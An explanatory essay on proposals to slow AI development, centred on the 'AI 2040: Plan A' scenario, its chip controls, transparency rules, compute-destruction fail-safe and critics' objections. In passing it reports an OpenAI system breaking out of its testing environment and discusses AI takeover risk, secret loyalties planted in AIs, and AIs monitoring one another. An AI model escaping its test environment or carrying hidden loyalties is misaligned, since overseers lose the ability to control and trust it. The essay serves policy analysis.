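How much a slowdown narrows the gap between two projects depends on which of them slow down and when. Suppose each project must drop from 70 times the normal pace of research to 20 times when it reaches a certain level of capability. If the rival reaches that level two months after the leader, the gap shrinks from 140 months of ordinary research to 40. If both slow down on the same date instead, the leader remains 140 months ahead, and the rival needs seven months to cover that distance. If only the leader slows down, the rival catches up in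 less than three months. Fear of that outcome prompts proposals for a merger.

A merger eliminates domestic rivals, but it may do less than expected to hold off a foreign one. Kokotajlo guessed in the Lawfare interview that ten times as much compute makes research about three times as fast. By that rule, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50% would make its research only about 50% faster.

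The real gaps between projects seem small so far. In the same interview, Kokotajlo estimated that American companies led China by about six months. Anthropic's research was then less than twice as fast as normal, so a six-month lead equaled less than a year of ordinary work. Harms also expects the leading Western companies to stay close together. But Kokotajlo thinks the step from fully automated AI research to superintelligence might take between a few months and a year. A project with a six-month lead could therefore complete much or all of that step before its nearest rival began it.

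Close competition between American companies could also end in a monopoly. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that several frontier companies in one country are "a monopoly waiting to happen", because the government could nationalise them and put one man in control of all their AIs.

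## The case for a slowdown that spreads AI across companies and countries

Kokotajlo and his colleagues looked for a slowdown that would leave several countries with their own frontier companies, so that no one government could take over all of them. In July 2026 they published "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario that the AI Futures Project called "the least bad plan we currently know of" in its announcement. Unlike "AI 2027", which was a forecast, the scenario is a recommendation. In the scenario, according to the AI Futures Project, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

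### How the deal would work

The United States and China don't trust each other, so their deal has to hold even if both try to cheat. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander describes how they would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide. The planners think this would find about 98.5% of them. Finally, the two countries would move the chips to data centres that inspectors from both sides can audit.

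Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train models, but only up to a ceiling on capabilities. The United States and China raise the ceiling together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it when AIs roughly match the most brilliant humans, and use those AIs to work on alignment. This is slow compared with an intelligence explosion but still fast by ordinary standards. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that governments would probably want to limit economic growth to one doubling a year.

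The plan's most unusual feature is "total research transparency". Companies could train new models only in special research data centres, where the code, the algorithms and most of what researchers did would be public. The models' weights and much of the training data would stay secret. Outsiders could buy time on the same machines and experiment on the newest models. Separate data centres would run finished models for customers, and Kokotajlo says this use would face no more monitoring than it does today.

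Publishing the research would help other companies catch up. With enough money for chips, a newcomer could train a model close to the frontier. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the scenario's authors, says the AI industry might come to resemble car-making, with many suppliers in many countries. Companies would also have less reason to race, since competitors could quickly copy any discovery.

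Kokotajlo does not think that more companies would be enough. He told Lawfare that even with ten frontier companies in ten countries, only those companies and their leaders would matter if nobody else knew how they trained and instructed their AIs. For example, if a president controlled a national AI programme, the Supreme Court couldn't judge whether he was using it unconstitutionally unless the justices knew what the AIs were doing, and Congress would have the same problem. Public records would also make it easier to notice a regulator punishing one company for something it let another do.

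Under Plan A, secret loyalties would be harder to plant in AIs because each step of training would leave a record. But one of the plan's authors acknowledged that most of the training data would be in a closed database that only AIs could search in full, so people would have to trust those AIs to report what they found. The plan would still have AIs from rival companies and countries watching one another, which a single project could not do.

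Transparency also helps cheats. The planners roughly estimate that 67% of progress on algorithms would leak to secret projects under total transparency, compared with 14% if researchers and auditors worked in sealed data centres and could not leave. They accept the leaks because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects.

### Who ends up in control under each plan

In the scenario, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the winner chooses among five plans. The plans range from Plan D, the fastest, to Plan S, the slowest, and they differ in who would probably control the most powerful AI.

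| Plan | What the United States does | Who would probably be in control |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races to superintelligence | The winning company or its government, unless the AIs take over |
| C | Slows down by a few months, using up its lead over China | A few American companies and officials |
| B | Slows down and also holds China back, by export controls, sabotage or even military strikes | Much the same people, with a larger role for the government and military |
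| A | Makes a verified deal with China to slow down | Companies in several countries, within limits that governments set |
| S | Makes a deal to shut down frontier development | Nobody has superintelligence, but governments police the ban |

Plan C resembles the slowdown ending of "AI 2027", which led to a merger and rule by committee. Plan B would give America more time, but only a government can impose export controls or attack foreign data centres, so the companies would probably become more dependent on the state. Plan A would remove much of the reason for a merger, because China would slow down too.

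Kokotajlo has become slightly more hopeful about Plan A. After an OpenAI system broke out of its testing environment in July, he raised his estimate of the chance that Plan A happens from 15% to 18%. He lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%.

### Who would set the limits?

Plan A spreads the ability to build AI more widely than it spreads authority over AI. A consortium of governments would set the ceiling on capabilities and decide which algorithms are too dangerous to use. Alexander describes the countries other than America and China as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

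The blogger 1a3orn objects that the deal has no real procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, the consortium rejects a training method because most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. 1a3orn sees no reason to expect bargaining power to produce wise decisions, and doubts that either superpower would sign without knowing how the two would resolve disagreements. One of the planners replied that they would welcome a better procedure and that even this loose arrangement would improve on the status quo, but this leaves unclear what each government would be agreeing to. 1a3orn also expects China to reject any system in which democracies could outvote it, so a fairer voting system might not help.

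1a3orn also fears that the deal could lead to authoritarian control of compute. Governments would have physical access to nearly all the machines that run AI, while people relied on AI for business, engineering and politics. Some services would promise to keep no record of customers' conversations, but by 1a3orn's account, the plan caps this fully private use at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, while allowing up to 100 billion to run without that promise. Kokotajlo's assurance about private use therefore looks much too broad. The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. The deal includes elaborate threats to stop either country from leaving, but nothing comparable to stop them from abolishing the privacy rules.

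The planner conceded in reply that governments could adopt Plan A and later make it more authoritarian, but argued that surveillance would be an even greater danger under Plans B, C and D, because there would be fewer frontier companies and the public would know less about how they trained their AIs. The planner also said Plan A would still work reasonably well with far more private use and without the ban on open-weight models, although terrorists might then eventually use such models to engineer pandemics.

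Alexander defends the chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Most of them require chip factories, large buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections. But one goes much further and would eventually give both America and China the power to halt the chips' work at any time.

Another critic argued more generally that for any plan that spreads power, there is a similar plan that leaves more of it with the governments in charge, and that those governments have every reason to prefer the similar plan. For instance, China might want Plan A without the privacy rules, and the United States might agree. A planner answered that there are degrees of concentration, and that a consortium including some real democracies would be far better than a single global dictator. This is a good reason to prefer Plan A to a race that one project wins, but it does not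 show that the consortium would keep its promises to everyone else.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to central planning, arguing that an elite would decide which research to allow and limit the world's compute and robots. He would prefer to proceed by trial and error. He also expects the deal to turn competition between companies into a more dangerous race between states.

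The planners reply that private companies would still develop the AI, and that tradable permits would replace direct orders where possible. Limits on algorithms, however, are particularly hard to enforce through a market. The planners also think a ten-year delay would leave more time for trial and error. An American president can already commandeer companies or block their exports, and published research would help people judge whether he was abusing those powers. But one planner conceded that Plan A would increase governments' involvement in AI, which is a drawback if they are likely to handle it badly.

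### What happens if the deal fails

Plan A restricts progress on algorithms but allows the world to build many more chips. Chips are easier to count and guard than ideas, and plentiful compute makes it practical to use safer but less efficient AIs, such as those that reason in readable language. The danger is that the chips would remain if the deal collapsed. Tom Davidson calls them "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*.

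The danger from the added compute depends on how much it speeds up research. Davidson calculates from the planners' figures that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By Kokotajlo's rule that ten times the compute triples the speed of research, each 100-fold increase would make research about nine times as fast. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about six weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and four or five days if it failed in 2040.

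Davidson uses a higher figure, which he also attributes to the planners, in which each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, the same explosion would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. On either estimate, a project that secretly started a few weeks early could have superintelligence before its rivals reacted. It could also start using all the algorithms that the consortium had let companies publish but not use.

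Spreading AI more widely would give a plotter inside one company more competitors, but it would also give more companies and countries the chips and knowledge to start a sudden race. Each would have a reason to move first if it thought another was about to.

The planners propose mutually assured compute destruction. America would put its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily seize them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's new chips would also stop working unless the other country kept sending coded permission. If the deal broke down, either country could disable the other's new chips, and the owners would destroy their data centres to keep the other country from capturing them. Each country would fall back on a protected reserve, roughly in line with its compute before the deal. Kokotajlo described this to Lawfare as a fail-safe that would be less likely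 to start a world war than missile strikes on data centres inside the two countries.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, thinks this kind of brake concentrates power less than most. In comments that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Buterin said that this brake would let any of two to five parties stop everyone's computing, while other brakes would let a few parties cut off people they dislike and exempt themselves.

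Davidson doubts that the threat would work. Inspectors might take days to notice a violation, and the intelligence explosion could be over by then. A country that cheated could disable the shutdown system or send troops to defend its data centres. With more than two powers, each country might be unable to reach all of its rivals' chips, so America might have to rely on China to stop Europe.

He worries most that leaders would not carry out the threat. If America cheated, China would have to either race or destroy both countries' data centres, along with the chip factories and robots that could quickly rebuild them. By then, those factories and robots could make up most of the economy. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation, but here that fear would discourage a country from punishing a cheat. 1a3orn adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree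 about whether an intelligence explosion had begun.

Davidson suggests limiting the number of chips at first and letting software improve slowly. This would leave less compute for a sudden race, but software improvements leak more easily and may produce AIs whose reasoning is harder to read. He thinks it would be easier to add chips later than to persuade countries to destroy them, though he is not sure which approach is safer.

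Davidson also worries that Plan A would help China. By 2040 China would have 20% of the world's compute and America would have 35%. In the reserves that reflect the balance before the deal, China has 8% and America has 80%. China would also know the best algorithms. If the deal failed and nobody destroyed the new chips, China might win the race, which Davidson thinks would probably lead to a single global dictator. He still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of this kind of dictatorship.

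The planners do not assume that the deal would last. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years. It puts the chance of a great future at 95% if the world follows Plan A well for a decade, 50% with a crude slowdown and 20% with none. The 95% assumes that things go largely as the scenario describes, so the chance from adopting Plan A would be considerably lower.

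### The case for shutting down altogether

Nate Soares of MIRI called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but doubted that it would work as written. In a response that Mowshowitz quotes, he predicted that people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thought the honest conclusion might be that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, but that people would be unlikely to listen. He saw some hope in trying Plan A because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S, the full shutdown.

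A shutdown would also avoid some of Plan A's dangers to liberty and the balance of power. If no one had superintelligence, no one could use it to seize control, and a ban on expanding compute would leave less of it for a sudden race. MIRI's *Summary* of its proposals on AI governance argues that an international "off switch" followed by a halt would help prevent authoritarian lock-in.

The planners' main objection is that a shutdown might not last. Alexander points to the New START nuclear treaty between America and Russia, which expired in 2026, and to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which he says barely survived two years. Technology would also keep improving. If researchers could eventually train dangerous AI on ordinary university computers, governments might need intrusive controls to stop them. A shutdown could therefore end up requiring more surveillance than Plan A, even if it required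 less at first. The planners are unsure of their choice, and one wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

Plan A ends around 2040 with governments giving AIs final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, if the AIs are reliably aligned. People would continue to make policy. An aligned AI would refuse to help a leader stage a coup, but this protection works only if alignment has been solved, and Soares expects the attempt to solve it to fail.

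### Milder brakes

Kokotajlo now regrets that nothing very important happens in the scenario until America and China make their deal. He told Lawfare that serious domestic regulation would probably be easier to achieve and would make a deal with China more likely. Several proposals in 2026 would have started with domestic measures. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, said such measures should not favour a few companies.

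In July, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an appeal for the U.S. government to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate this with other countries. Kokotajlo found it very encouraging that OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed the appeal. With that power, the executive branch might selectively slow companies it disliked. Publishing the decisions and having courts review them would make that harder.

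OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Tying limits to capability rather than a date could help companies that are behind. But if the leading companies chose how to measure capability and judged the safeguards, they could design the rules to suit themselves.

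OpenAI suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December that this misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company that gamed the measure could keep advancing while its more honest competitors waited.

Antitrust law is also an obstacle to agreements between competitors. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance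 from regulators. A broad exemption could let the largest companies set the pace of AI development for everyone else, but without legal clarity, companies may leave any slowdown to the government.
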